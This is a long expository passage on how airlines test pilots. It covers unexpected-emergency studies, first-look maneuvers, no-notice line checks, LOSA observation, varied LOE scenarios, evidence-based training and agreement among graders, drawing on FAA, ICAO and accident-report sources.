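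When the crew lowers the landing gear, one of the main hydraulic systems loses all its fluid and the nose gear does not lock, so the crew has to break off the approach. They cannot raise the gear again, and the extra drag doubles the fuel consumption. Fuel that would have lasted nearly an hour now lasts about 25 minutes. In that time, the crew has to work through long checklists, choose a runway and calculate whether it is long enough. On the second approach, the slats or flaps (movable surfaces that let an airplane fly slowly) jam, which requires another set of checklists. A crew that manages all this lands with about five minutes of fuel left.

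This scenario tests whether a crew can decide which parts of a procedure to leave out, something a known maneuver cannot do. Haslbeck and colleagues predicted that crews would either fail to finish the checklists in time or not start them. Their paper describes the scenario and the measurements, including eye tracking and recordings of the crews' speech, but reports no results. The study also had no announced version for comparison, so even the full results could not show how much worse crews do because they don't know the emergency in advance.

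Haslbeck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar lesson. In 2007, Nikolic and Sarter presented 12 Boeing 747 pilots with three unusual events. One was a difficult and unexpected instruction to climb, and the other two involved confusion about what the automation was doing. All the pilots struggled at some point, and nearly all failed to diagnose the situation properly.

The new study also dealt with volunteer bias, a problem that affects most of this research. In earlier work by the same group, some pilots volunteered, while the airline selected others at random and required them to take part. The volunteers were among the best performers. Haslbeck and colleagues therefore recommend testing pilots who did not volunteer, especially when participants could fail. If the same bias affects other studies, ordinary crews would do worse than the published results suggest. It is less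 clear whether the gap between the expected and unexpected versions would also be larger, since weaker pilots might do worse on both.

### What pilots and evaluators think

Pilots themselves are more optimistic. *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures* (Cruit, Kochan and colleagues, 2022), a study commissioned by the FAA, is based on interviews of about an hour each with 50 airline pilots. The first ten and many of the other 40 were instructors or evaluators. Most thought that pilots generally handle unexpected events well, though some pilots do so better than others. They were also confident in their own abilities, averaging 4.25 out of 5 on a questionnaire that included the statement that they could handle the most difficult situations in flying.

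Asked about the most surprising events of their careers, the pilots most often described airplane system failures, a category that includes engine, hydraulic and landing gear failures. Some of these are among the most heavily rehearsed events in aviation, but even after years of practice they evidently still surprised pilots on ordinary flights. When no procedure fit, pilots said they adapted one they knew or drew on past experience. One pilot recognized that smoke was coming from an electrical fire because they had dealt with such a fire before.

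Most participants had received some training for unexpected events, but a few said it involved no real surprise. Many asked for more simulator sessions, particularly with unexpected or startling events. The evaluators' views deserve some weight because they have watched many other pilots being tested. But the researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts, and they stress that they collected opinions and did not measure performance. We would also expect people who regularly pass their checks to be highly confident, so their confidence doesn't show whether the checks are good.

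### How two crews had trained before the accidents of 2009

Two accidents in 2009 drew attention to stall training. In each, a pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. In February, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a turboprop, crashed on approach to Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. In June, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board.

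In the Colgan accident, the captain pulled back on the control column when the stick shaker activated, shaking the column as a warning. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its 2010 report that this led to the stall. It found that his actions did not match his training and were consistent with startle and confusion. It also found that the stall training airlines gave at the time did not fully prepare the crew for an unexpected stall in that type of airplane. Pilots practiced recovering at the first warning, much as Appendix F requires in the check, but the training did not cover recovery from a full stall.

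Besides the lack of surprise in training, the board found that the captain had persistent weaknesses in basic aircraft control that nobody had adequately addressed. He had also failed several flight tests during his career. His case therefore does not show that a pilot who consistently does well on known checks will fail when an emergency is unexpected.

On Air France 447, the airspeed readings briefly became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. CAA New Zealand's *Startle!* (2017) summarizes the finding as largely the crew's failure to understand and cope with this problem. In their 2012 final report, the French investigators, the BEA, found that the copilots had received no high-altitude training in flying the airplane by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They also criticized recurrent training more generally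 because its exercises were repetitive and well known to crews, and so did not develop or test the ability to react to the unexpected.

Later writers have drawn conclusions that go beyond these findings. Peng and colleagues attribute the Colgan crash to a misjudgment caused by an unexpected stall, but the captain's response came before the stall. In an Inside Science article about Air France 447, Landman guessed, based on her model of surprise, that pilots with varied experience would handle emergencies best. Smith, another commentator in the article, argued for a return to traditional flying skills, such as recovering from a high-altitude stall. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they are inferences about what might have helped, and the investigators could not test them.

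The two accidents have different implications for proficiency checks. The Air France copilots had hardly trained for the situation they faced, so the effect of surprise can't be separated from that of lack of practice. US airlines have since had to add full stalls to their training to address a similar lack of practice. The Colgan captain, by contrast, had practiced the correct response to a stick shaker in training but did the opposite when the warning came on an ordinary approach.

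## First-look maneuvers, line checks without notice and observation without penalty

Three methods can help airlines find weaknesses like the Colgan captain's before they lead to an accident. US airlines in the AQP grade first-look maneuvers, which pilots fly in recurrent training before any briefing or practice. These airlines may also send check pilots onto ordinary flights without notice. Airlines in several countries have used a third method, the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which observers record how crews fly on ordinary flights and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observers see.

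### How a first-look maneuver works

The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), advisory circular 120-54A, sets out the procedure. The airline chooses maneuvers that pilots are likely to lose proficiency in because they rarely practice them, and an FAA review team approves the list. The airline may add maneuvers that pilots are supposed to fly often on ordinary trips, to check whether those trips keep them proficient.

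Nobody may brief the crew on first-look maneuvers before the first attempt, and the instructor must record the grade before the pilot repeats the maneuver. The grade therefore reflects what the pilot has retained since the last training session, which may have been a year earlier. Instructors use the same scale and criteria as in the maneuvers validation, the session in which pilots must show that they can fly each maneuver to standard.

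The airline can choose where in the training to place the maneuver, and the FAA lists the options without ranking them. If the maneuver comes first in a simulator session, the grade is the purest measure of retention, but pilots who have been through the program before may guess what is happening. If the crew warms up on briefed maneuvers first, a poor grade is less likely to mean that the pilot was still getting used to the simulator, though the warm-up also provides some practice. The maneuver can also come up during a line-oriented flight, where it is easiest to disguise but hardest to separate from everything else the crew is doing.

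A first look is a "no-jeopardy" event. A pilot who flies the maneuver badly does not fail a check, but must train to proficiency in it before the LOE, the main graded session. An ordinary instructor may grade the maneuver. If the airline wants a good grade on a critical maneuver to count toward the maneuvers validation as well, a qualified evaluator must do the grading.

First-look maneuvers are mainly meant to measure crews as a group, so penalties would add little. The FAA requires them whenever evaluations are further apart than the traditional interval for checks and training. That interval is normally six months for captains, but an evaluation period in the AQP usually lasts 12, so the airline has to show that crews keep their skills over the longer gap. An airline that later asks to extend its whole training cycle from 24 months to as many as 36 must show that its people keep their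 skills under the existing schedule. First-look grades are an obvious source of that evidence.

The results are more reliable for the group than for any one pilot. Suppose 400 pilots fly the same unbriefed maneuver and 60 of them, or 15 percent, fall below the standard. The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the airline would notice if the share rose to 25 percent the next year. But any one of the 60 might usually meet the standard and have flown badly that day.

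An airline can see a trend only if its grading scale is fine enough. Airlines in the AQP store first-look grades, without names, in a database along with results from other sessions. Johnson and Goldsmith, who worked with several airlines on these databases and on grading, report in *A Guide to the Evaluation Aspects of Entering AQP* that when a scale had two acceptable grades and one unacceptable one, instructors rated virtually every performance acceptable. Yet instructors grading LOE events could reliably distinguish three or four levels of acceptable flying. On the coarser scale, a fleet's performance could fall from excellent to barely adequate with little change in its grades.

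### What first-look grades have shown

Airlines don't publish most first-look grades, but Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, published results for 30 pilots at US carriers. During recurrent training, each pilot flew five maneuvers without a briefing: a takeoff, an instrument approach, a holding pattern, a missed approach and an engine failure at V1. They could use only the basic instruments, without the automatic throttle, the moving map or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.

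A check pilot graded each maneuver from 1 to 5. A 4 meant the pilot had met the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate, the license an airline captain needs, and a 3 meant minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected. The average grade was below 4 for every maneuver, with the highest for the takeoff, at 3.2, and the lowest for the holding pattern, at less than 2.4.

These grades do not show how much the missing briefing mattered, because no comparison group flew the same maneuvers after a briefing and all the pilots had to do without equipment they use every day. The pattern of grades suggests a lack of practice. Pilots regularly refer to the basic instruments during takeoff, where they did best, but almost never fly a holding pattern by those instruments alone. A first look is designed to detect this kind of decline.

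The pilots had not expected to do so badly. Before anyone knew the results, 53 percent strongly agreed that they could fly a takeoff, an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach using only basic instruments, and 47 percent somewhat agreed. Gillen concludes that they had a false sense of confidence. That seems fair for the group, but the results are averages, and some pilots may have judged their own ability correctly.

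In Plane & Pilot's *Home Schooling*, airline pilot Jeremy King writes that his old, traditional proficiency checks followed much the same script every year. Under the AQP, he says, instructors still brief most of the maneuvers extensively, but they don't brief the first-look ones.

Despite the ban on briefing, pilots can hear about a maneuver from colleagues who trained a week earlier, though an airline can make such tips less useful by sampling maneuvers from a longer list. Pilots also expect trouble in a simulator, so an unbriefed engine failure probably surprises them less than the unannounced stall did in the Dutch experiment. The evaluation phase of EBT, which comes before the training in each module, has the same limitation.

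### Line checks without notice

A line check is an evaluation of a crew during an ordinary flight, so the pilots cannot expect a string of simulated failures. In the AQP, a captain normally has one every year, in the middle month of the evaluation period or the month on either side, and so knows to within three months when it will come. The check pilot assesses how well each pilot flies that type of airplane and works as part of a crew. A pilot whose overall performance is unsatisfactory must complete retraining before returning to line flying.

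With the FAA's approval, an airline may replace these scheduled checks with random ones. Section 121.915 of the FAA's regulations, *Continuing qualification curriculum*, prohibits the airline from notifying the crew before the evaluation. Each captain must have at least one such check every 24 months, and each year the airline must conduct at least half as many checks as it has captains. The checks must also cover every region where the airline flies.

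An airline with 2,000 captains must conduct at least 1,000 no-notice line checks a year, or about 19 a week. If it scheduled the checks, it would have to conduct 2,000 a year. The no-notice minimum therefore means half as many checks, but each is harder to prepare for.

The minimum over two years is 2,000 checks, exactly one for each captain. An airline that does only the minimum cannot check anyone twice, so a captain checked in January of the first year can relax until the two years are over, while one still unchecked by the end of the second autumn knows that a check must come soon.

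To avoid this, the airline could draw a new random half of its captains each year, so that a captain who has just had a check could no longer rule out another. On average, 500 captains would have a check in both years, 1,000 would have one and 500 would have none. The airline would have to check the last 500 to satisfy the 24-month rule, which would bring the two-year total to 2,500 checks, compared with the 4,000 it would otherwise schedule.

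A check is unlikely on any particular flight under either plan. A captain who makes 300 flights a year and is checked once every two years has about a 1 in 600 chance of being checked on a given flight. Few people would study for a check at those odds, so the result probably fairly reflects what the captain knows without special preparation.

A line check without notice shows less about how the captain behaves when nobody is watching, because the crew knows it is being checked once the check pilot boards and sits in the cockpit. An account of IranAir's safety audits, published by the Flight Safety Foundation, notes that line checks can put pilots under considerable pressure because those who fail can be punished.

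A line check also shows almost nothing about how a captain handles emergencies, because they are rare in daily flying. Suppose, for illustration, that an engine fails on one flight in 100,000. The airline with 2,000 captains, conducting 1,000 checks a year, would expect a check pilot to see an engine failure about once a century. A good line check shows that a captain can run a normal flight properly, including the weather, delays and radio calls, but it cannot replace the simulator for testing emergencies.

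### Why LOSA does without penalties

The designers of LOSA began with the problem of how crews behave in front of a check pilot. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) traces the method to a 1994 request from Delta Air Lines. Delta had a new course in crew resource management, which covers skills such as leadership, communication and sharing work in the cockpit, and managers wanted to know whether pilots used these skills on real flights. Simulator sessions and line checks were good at finding pilots who lacked proficiency, but many managers thought they gave a poor picture of how crews worked together.

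Delta asked researchers at the University of Texas to observe ordinary flights. They worried most that pilots would mistake the project for another line check and put on an act. Pilots were assured by letter that the observations were not checks and that the data would go straight to the university. Robert Helmreich, who led the university's project, told the Flight Safety Foundation (2005) that the study covered 480 flights.

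*Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives one main reason to expect crews to behave better than usual during a check. On a real flight, crews have to balance safety against the pressure to get the job done, but in a simulator they have no passengers to deliver, so they can follow every procedure. ICAO considers behavior in training and line checks only an approximation of what crews do unobserved.

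The second reason is that experienced pilots learn shortcuts. According to the FAA's guide for airlines, *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), these rarely appear in line checks. Some shortcuts reflect expertise that other pilots could learn from, while others rest on mistaken ideas about what is safe. Pilots are unlikely to report the bad ones, since a practice that everyone follows soon seems normal. An airline that relies on checks and voluntary reports may never learn of either kind.

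A crew that performs badly on a line check while trying to impress the examiner probably has a serious problem. When a crew performs well, the airline learns that it can follow the procedures, but not whether it usually does.

LOSA is designed to give crews less reason to put on an act. The observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat on a regularly scheduled flight, never on a training flight or a line check. Most observers are line pilots from the same airline, chosen from candidates that both management and the pilots' union accept. They leave names, dates and flight numbers off their forms, and any crew may refuse to take an observer, who then finds another flight. Management and the union sign an agreement that the airline will not use the data for discipline. ICAO's manual reports that the Texas project had made more than 6,000 observations by 2002, none of which had led to discipline.

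The FAA recommends sending pilots a letter about the audit at least a month before it begins and a reminder a week before. The audit still works despite this notice, because pilots have little reason to prepare for an observation that cannot affect their jobs. The FAA also advises airlines to observe at least 50 flights in each fleet and to wait at least a year after a major accident, because pilots would be unusually sensitive to being watched during that time.

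### What LOSA found, and whether crews still act

According to an ICAO manual, audits at more than ten airlines in the early 1990s showed clearly that crews practiced crew resource management quite differently on the line from how training departments depicted it. ICAO also describes small errors, such as a wrong frequency or a wrongly set altitude, as an inevitable part of a routine flight. Crews catch most of them before they do harm. A record of passes and failures would contain little about these errors or about how crews work on the line.

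Continental Airlines had the best-known success. After its first full LOSA in 1996, the airline trained all its pilots in managing errors and made other changes. It repeated the audit in 2000. Klinect and colleagues quote Don Gunther, the airline's manager of human factors training, who reported better use of checklists and 70 percent fewer approaches that failed to meet the airline's criteria for stability.

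A fall of that size is impressive, but Gunther's own department was partly responsible for the program he was reporting on, and there was no comparison airline. Other things could also have changed over the four years. Pilots who had been through the new training would have had a better idea of what the observers were looking for, so some of the improvement may have come from pilots behaving better while they were being watched.

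The method's supporters accept that observation still has some effect. The LOSA Collaborative, an organization that runs audits for airlines, excludes proficiency checks because of what it calls "angel performance". Its *What makes LOSA different from other observational methods?* describes observation by peers as only one step closer to letting people work freely. In *General Questions*, about similar audits of maintenance and ramp workers, the FAA acknowledges that people may change their behavior when a program starts but expects them to ease back into their usual habits when the observers are colleagues. That is plausible for a mechanic who sees observers over many shifts, but a pilot may be observed on only one flight and so have less time to relax.

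There are some signs that crews do not completely change their behavior when observed. Klinect and colleagues report few, if any, refusals, and they list high rates of deliberate noncompliance with particular procedures among the patterns an audit can reveal. A pilot who knowingly breaks a rule in front of an observer is evidently not trying hard to impress. But pilots may break only the rules that everybody breaks and hide anything more embarrassing, so the error rates from an audit should be treated as minimum estimates.

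Independent evidence on LOSA is scarce. Joseph and Moulin (2005), in *Line Operations Safety Analysis using Naturalistically Gathered Expertise*, reviewed the method for the French civil aviation authority and found that most of the documents came from LOSA's developers and only a few were critical. They also doubted that observers could classify errors reliably by watching alone. If a pilot uses the wrong words on the radio, the cause could be poor communication, a slip in procedure or a lack of knowledge, and the observer may need to ask the pilot which it was. LOSA observers do interview crews, but mainly for suggestions about safety and training. This criticism applies more to LOSA's explanations of errors than to its counts of visible events such as unstable approaches.

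A stronger test would use flight recorders, which collect data whether or not an observer is aboard, much as AI developers can monitor models in real use. An airline could compare the share of unstable approaches in its audit with the share in recorder data from the same fleet and months. If the audit's share were noticeably lower, the crews were probably being more careful than usual. The airline would have to compare averages, because observers do not record which flights they were on.

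### Notice, penalty and realism compared

The three methods differ in what the crew knows, what it stands to lose and how closely the test resembles a real emergency.

| | First-look maneuver | Line check without notice | LOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The pilot knows the training date but gets no briefing on the maneuver | None until the check pilot arrives | A letter about a month ahead, and the crew may refuse |
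| Consequence of a poor performance | Retraining before the LOE | No line flying until retraining is complete | None for the crew |
| Setting | Simulator | Ordinary flight | Ordinary flight |
| Emergencies | Yes, if they are on the list | Almost never | Almost never |
| Best evidence of | How well crews as a group retain a skill | Whether a captain can run a normal flight without special preparation | What crews across the airline usually do |

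The random line check gives crews the least notice but has the most serious consequences, while LOSA gives the most notice and has no consequences for the crew. An airline could not easily combine short notice with no consequences by observing pilots secretly. The FAA warns that pilots who think an audit is a way to spy on them will be on their best behavior, and Klinect and colleagues consider an audit without the pilots' trust no more than an elaborate line check.

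To test how pilots handle emergencies, the airline has to rely on the first look, which uses a list of standard maneuvers. A pilot who flies an unbriefed engine failure well has shown that the skill lasted from one training session to the next. The same pilot might still not know what to do if an engine failure looked like a different problem.

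## Varying the scenario from one check to the next

An examiner who wants to see how pilots handle an engine failure that looks like another problem needs a test in which the pilots have to work out what is wrong. The LOE, the AQP's graded simulator flight, can do this because an airline can change what happens in it from one crew to the next. How much this helps depends on whether the airline changes the events themselves or only recombines them.

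### How an LOE differs from a series of maneuvers

The standard for a maneuver is usually a set of numerical limits. In a steep turn, for example, the pilot may stray no more than 100 feet in altitude and 5 knots in airspeed (Baker and Dismukes, 2002). After the maneuver, the examiner can reset the simulator for the next one. An LOE runs without interruption, so a problem continues until the crew solves it or lands.

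US airlines helped to develop this approach. *Line Operational Simulations* (1994), a working paper by the LOFT Design Focus Group of the airlines' trade association, the ATA, attributed at least 70 percent of airline accidents and incidents over the previous 20 years to weak crew coordination, workload management and decision making. It concluded that the fixed package of maneuvers covered only some of the skills pilots need. In the AQP, a pilot must therefore perform the maneuvers well and also pass an LOE that tests flying and crew skills together (Longridge, *Overview of the Advanced Qualification Program*).

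Designers build the flight from event sets, which are groups of linked events, usually in one phase of the flight. According to the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Line-Operational Simulations* (2015), an event set consists of a trigger that starts the main problem, distractors that draw the crew's attention away from it, and supporting events that supply the normal work of that phase.

The FAA's example is a winter flight with eight event sets, from preparation at the gate to parking. During the first, an engine fails to come up to speed when the crew starts it, but it starts when they try again, and the problem has no further effect. In cruise, an engine has a severe compressor stall, a breakdown of the airflow inside it, which no checklist fixes. The crew has to descend on one engine, decide that it cannot go back to Seattle, work out the time and distance to Eugene, Oregon, and land there in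 winter weather.

Some event sets involve a problem that the crew can contain but not fix, such as an overheating generator drive that somebody has to keep watching. Others may have no procedure to follow, as when bad weather closes the destination and the crew has to choose another airport. A well-designed event set may have several acceptable solutions. The evaluator plays the controllers, the dispatcher and the cabin crew, and has to go along with any reasonable plan.

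An LOE therefore restores most of the steps that a known maneuver leaves out, though pilots still expect something to go wrong. The FAA describes many pilots as "hypervigilant" in these sessions.

### How evaluators grade the flight

The FAA's sample grade sheet for the cruise phase has nine items, each rated from 1 to 5. They include using the flight management system well, finding a suitable airport, briefing the flight attendants and agreeing on a backup plan. The evaluator also gives each pilot one grade for technical skill and another for crew resource management. The evaluator must explain any rating of 1 or 2 and any unobserved item.

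To make grading less subjective, designers choose narrow behaviors that an evaluator can see or hear. For example, the evaluator notes whether a first officer reported the airplane's weight and balance at the right time, rather than judging the officer's communication in general. The FAA reports that evaluators trained in this way can grade crew skills as consistently as technical ones. But narrow behaviors are easier to rehearse. A crew that knows the evaluator is listening for a backup plan can announce one without having thought much about it.

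In the original design, each event set received one grade, however long it lasted. Airlines found this awkward and now usually grade each phase of flight. A crew handling the compressor stall in the FAA's example therefore gets four grades, from cruise to parking. These show the airline where the crew got into trouble, but they are not independent, because a crew that picks a poor airport in cruise may have a harder descent and landing.

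Airlines do not have to fail a pilot for poor crew resource management alone. The FAA allows them to assume instead that it will almost always lead to a technical failure, which the evaluator can record. Under that policy, a crew that cooperates badly but has no technical failure can pass.

### Scenarios that crews passed on

To create a new LOE, an airline has to choose the scenario's objectives, search incident reports for suitable events, script the radio calls and prepare the flight papers. At least two crews should fly it before the FAA approves it. Bowers, Jentsch and Baker (1997), in *Rapidly reconfigurable event-set based line operational evaluation scenarios*, described developing such scenarios as complex, expensive and slow. Airlines therefore had few of them, and in some cases crews may have told one another what was in them, which would make the grades less valid and less reliable.

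Bowers and colleagues raise this as a possibility and give no measured rate. Pilots have discussed it more openly. In *7ER LOE Scenarioes*, a thread on an internet forum for Delta pilots, a user called mispoken (2017) asked for a list of the scenarios to prepare for, having heard that the airline recycled the same six. One pilot described a recent scenario with smoke in the cabin after departure, and another believed there were seven choices and suggested looking in the instructors' guide. Two others objected to discussing the details in public.

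Pilots call such inside information "gouge". In *AQP scenarios this year (LASA)* (2014), a thread on the same site's forum for regional airlines, one pilot said he would gladly read it because his job was at stake. Others thought it did more harm than good. One described a crew that noticed a problem earlier than planned in the scenario, followed the gouge anyway and failed.

These anonymous posts cannot show how many pilots share scenarios or whether the details were right. But they suggest that a leak can make a crew look better than it is if it already knows the answer, or worse if it responds to the rumor instead of the airplane. Either way, the evaluator learns less about how the crew would handle the same problem on an ordinary flight.

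### Software that assembles new flights

From 1997, the FAA supported software that could produce scenarios faster than crews could share them. Jentsch, Bowers and Berry (2001) describe it in *Generating Line-Oriented Flight Simulation Scenarios With The Rrloe Computerized Tool Set*. RRLOE stands for "Rapidly Reconfigurable Event Set-Based LOEs". The software combined event sets for the different phases into one coherent flight, and airlines in the AQP received it in 2000. Jentsch and colleagues say the method makes scenarios less predictable, but their paper only demonstrates the tool and doesn't test whether pilots could still guess what was coming.

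How quickly airlines could create new scenarios also depended on the paperwork. Longridge, who worked for the FAA, wrote that airlines had an "acute need" for such tools, and that the tools must also generate the flight documents and a grade sheet for each new scenario. The FAA removed another delay by agreeing to approve event sets individually, so an airline can combine approved sets into a new LOE without seeking approval again.

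Airlines can also vary a flight without special software. The evaluator may change the departure or arrival airport during the session, or choose among several failures at a set point. Or the airline can write two scenarios, A and B, whose matching event sets start and end with the airplane in the same condition, so the evaluator can switch between scenarios at any point. With six event sets in each scenario, this gives 2⁶, or 64, versions, but the evaluator needs to learn only 12 event sets.

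An airline can combine event sets only if each one ends in a state from which the next can begin. An event set that ends with a failed engine cannot lead into a normal approach on two engines. Simple problems are easy to mix because they don't affect the rest of the flight, but a compressor stall in cruise largely determines what follows. The problems that reveal most about a crew's judgment are therefore the hardest to rearrange.

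### Keeping the difficulty equal

The FAA considers it essential to control the difficulty of an LOE, since pilots should not struggle because they were given a harder one. Airlines typically rate every task in advance. On one carrier's scale, a normal descent scores 1, a takeoff in clear weather 2, an unreliable speed indication 3, an incapacitated pilot 4 and a landing with jammed flaps 5. The designer adds up the points for all the events and swaps some of them if the total falls outside an acceptable range, such as 35 to 45.

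This rules out very large differences, but a scenario with 45 points still has almost 30 percent more than one with 35. Scenarios with equal totals can also be very different flights. Twenty events worth 2 points each total 40 and would give a crew a busy but fairly ordinary day. Eight events worth 5 points each also total 40, but the crew would face one disaster after another, and no sensible designer would approve that scenario.

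Adding points also assumes that events do not make each other worse, although the FAA itself notes that weather or a controller's instructions can compound a complex problem. The ratings also do not account for what the crew has heard about an event, so a jammed flap is worth 5 points whether it surprises the crew or a colleague mentioned it the week before.

### Unpredictable order and unpredictable content

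Suppose an airline divides its LOE into five phases of flight and has six event sets for each phase. If any event set can follow any from the phase before, the airline can assemble 7,776 different flights (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6). But a pilot who has learned all 30 event sets has already met every event that any of those flights can contain.

Pilots could learn most of the 30 event sets quite quickly from colleagues. If each colleague describes one randomly assembled LOE in full, a particular event set has a 5 in 6 chance of being absent from each description. After n descriptions, the chance that the pilot has heard of it is 1 − (5/6)ⁿ. The next table shows how this affects the pilot's own LOE.

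| Reports heard | Chance that one matches the pilot's whole flight | Familiar event sets, on average (of 5) | Chance that all 5 are familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 3.0 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 4.2 | 41% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 4.9 | 88% |

After hearing ten reports, the pilot has almost no chance of having heard about exactly the same flight, but a 41 percent chance of having heard about everything in it. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues forget details and real event sets do not all fit together. Still, the number of combinations is a poor measure of how unpredictable a check is. Adding one event set to each of the five phases would more than double the number of possible flights, to 16,807, but pilots would have only five new event sets to learn about.

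Shuffling is still useful because a crew that knows the possible events but not which one is coming has to identify the problem before choosing a checklist, and cannot rehearse a single sequence. In the FAA's example of branching, pilots may know that they will have one of three electrical failures in cruise. They have to recognize which one, but they can study all three the night before. Shuffling therefore tests whether pilots can tell known problems apart, but the airline needs unfamiliar content to test whether they can deal with a problem they have not prepared for.

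The FAA's guidance does not clearly separate the two. It advises airlines to update their scenarios at least once a year and says that no pilot should normally fly an identical scenario twice. An airline could follow the second recommendation for a long time by rearranging the same event sets. If it instead replaced one of the six event sets in each of the five phases every year, a pilot who knew all the old sets would have about a 60 percent chance of getting at least one new set. The airline could guarantee every pilot a new set by always including one of those five in the scenario.

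According to the FAA, AQP airlines commonly base each year's scenarios on problems their own pilots reported the year before. This keeps the scenarios current, but pilots who read the airline's safety bulletins may recognize some of them.

### Evidence-based training

EBT changes both what happens in the simulator and what the airline grades, which is a set of general competencies. According to ICAO's *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013), an international working group developed the method after airlines and others called in 2007 for a review of pilot training.

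The program runs in a three-year cycle of modules, each with three phases. The evaluation comes first, before the crew has practiced. The crew usually receives the flight papers and the ground rules but no list of failures, because the instructor wants to find out what each pilot needs to work on. In the maneuvers training phase, crews generally know which drills they will practice, since the instructor has little reason to hide them. In scenario-based training, the crew again flies a realistic flight without knowing every event, but the purpose is to learn, and the instructor can coach.

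Instructors grade by competency. Under the *Evidence-Based Training Implementation Guide* (2024) from IATA, the airlines' international trade association, the instructor collects examples of observable behavior, compares them with the required standard and converts the result to a number. A pilot who deals with a hydraulic leak and one who deals with a sick passenger can both be graded on problem solving. This makes it easier to give crews different events, because the grade is no longer tied to a particular maneuver.

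Airlines also group malfunctions that make similar demands on a crew, so that one can replace another. IATA treats this as a separate step in designing a program and does the same for types of approach. The method has a weakness similar to that of the difficulty points. IATA defines a critical malfunction without regard to the weather or the rest of the flight, but two equivalent failures may not be equally hard when one occurs over mountains at night.

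Regulators have adopted EBT gradually. ICAO approved provisions for it in 2012. In *Evidence-Based Training* (2012), Voss, then head of the Flight Safety Foundation and a longtime critic of training standards, called the approval a breakthrough he had not expected for years. EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024) covers the two European versions, "mixed" and "baseline". Under mixed EBT, which dates from a 2015 decision, airlines combine EBT with traditional checks. Baseline EBT, which a 2020 regulation introduced, replaces those checks. EASA's *Evidence Based Training* records the first airlines approved for the baseline version.

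EBT remains voluntary for European airlines. In Britain, the UK CAA's *ARO.OPS.226 Approval and oversight of evidence-based training programmes* requires inspectors to be trained in EBT and the regulator to assess whether an airline can run it. Elsewhere, adoption depends on when each country writes ICAO's provisions into its own regulations, which Halldale's *Competency-Based Training Faces New Demands As Its Scope Expands* gives as a reason for the uneven spread of competency-based training. US airlines that drop the traditional check do so through the AQP.

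Supporters of the two systems disagree about how different they are. Critics of the AQP say it focuses on tasks and procedures and gives too little attention to non-technical skills. Halldale's *Clearing the Confusion About AQP, CBTA, & EBT* counters that the AQP was the first system to integrate crew resource management into all parts of pilot training, and that it pioneered the LOE.

There is little direct evidence that EBT makes flying safer. EASA expected it to contribute to a significant improvement in safety, but this was a forecast in an assessment of the new rules. Accidents are so rare that a single airline would need many years of records to detect a change. For now, the better evidence that variety improves performance comes from a simulator experiment on unpredictable practice rather than from airlines that have adopted EBT.

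Instructors also find parts of the method difficult. Varney, quoted in Halldale's *EBT Review Reveals What Really Works in Pilot Training*, says people are still nervous about grading non-technical skills and not fully confident in how they classify what they see. Varney also criticizes instructors who do little coaching on the second day, which should be the most valuable part.

### How far graders agree

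If evaluators disagree about the same flight, their grades for different flights will be even harder to compare. Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues, in *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, tested agreement on a single flight by showing 28 instructors and evaluators at a major US airline a 25-minute video of a crew flying an LOE. An engine failed after V1, and the crew abandoned an approach on the remaining engine, then tried again with limited fuel and a tailwind.

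The evaluators marked whether the crew had performed each of 29 actions. On average, their answers agreed with the designers' 79.6 percent of the time. This is barely better than the 79.3 percent that someone would have scored by ticking every box without watching, since the crew had performed 23 of the actions. The evaluators did notice most of the omissions, but they credited the crew with 32 percent of the actions it had not taken and missed 17 percent of those it had.

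The evaluators also rated each of the three event sets on a four-point scale, from unsatisfactory to above average. For two of the three, the ratings covered the whole scale, so the same performance would have failed with one evaluator and earned the top grade from another.

The evaluators were using a new grade sheet for the first time, and some misunderstood it, so the study probably underestimates how well they could grade with practice. But they only had to watch a video, while in a real LOE they would also have been running the simulator and playing the controllers. Goldsmith and colleagues suspected that many of the differences were real disagreements about how well the crew had flown, because individual evaluators' detailed marks were mostly consistent with their overall ratings.

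Other results are better. In *Reliability of CRM Evaluations*, an index of agreement for five event sets at a regional airline was 0.86 for crew resource management and 0.85 for technical performance, where 1 means complete agreement. Researchers have used 0.6 or 0.7 as a minimum for ratings of crews. Evaluators can evidently agree quite well, and crew skills need not be harder to grade than flying. But airlines cannot take this for granted, so the AQP requires them to train their graders and recalibrate them periodically, according to the American Institutes for Research's *Gold Standards Training*.

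### Variety and comparable grades

The main objection to varied checks is that they can be unfair. Suppose 3 percent of pilots fail one version of an LOE and 6 percent fail another. A pilot who gets the second version is twice as likely to be taken off the line as an equally skilled pilot who gets the first. The FAA similarly calls nonstandard use of a graded scenario unfair to the pilot, so it wants evaluators to follow the script closely.

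Designers can answer that they control the difficulty and that competencies give different flights a common scale. Both measures help, but they rely on judgment, and the study of the 28 evaluators shows how widely judgments can vary. That study also weakens the case for a fixed scenario, because the evaluators all watched the same flight and their grades still were not comparable. Using one scenario for everybody removes only one source of unfairness, and if the scenario leaks, it adds another, because some pilots will have friends who can tell them about it and others won't.

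The AQP partly avoids the conflict by using two tests. Grades from the maneuvers validation are easier to compare, and the LOE can vary more because it is not the only test of whether the pilot can fly on one engine.

*Airline Pilots' Experiences in and Reactions to Their Check Rides*, a nationwide survey in the United States, tested the prediction that pilots would find the LOE more useful because it is closer to ordinary flying. Pilots rated both tests favorably, with no significant difference between them. The sample was representative and the survey had enough statistical power to detect a meaningful difference, so the result is good evidence about pilots' opinions. It is weaker evidence about the tests themselves, since few pilots ever have an emergency that would show whether the result of their last LOE was accurate.

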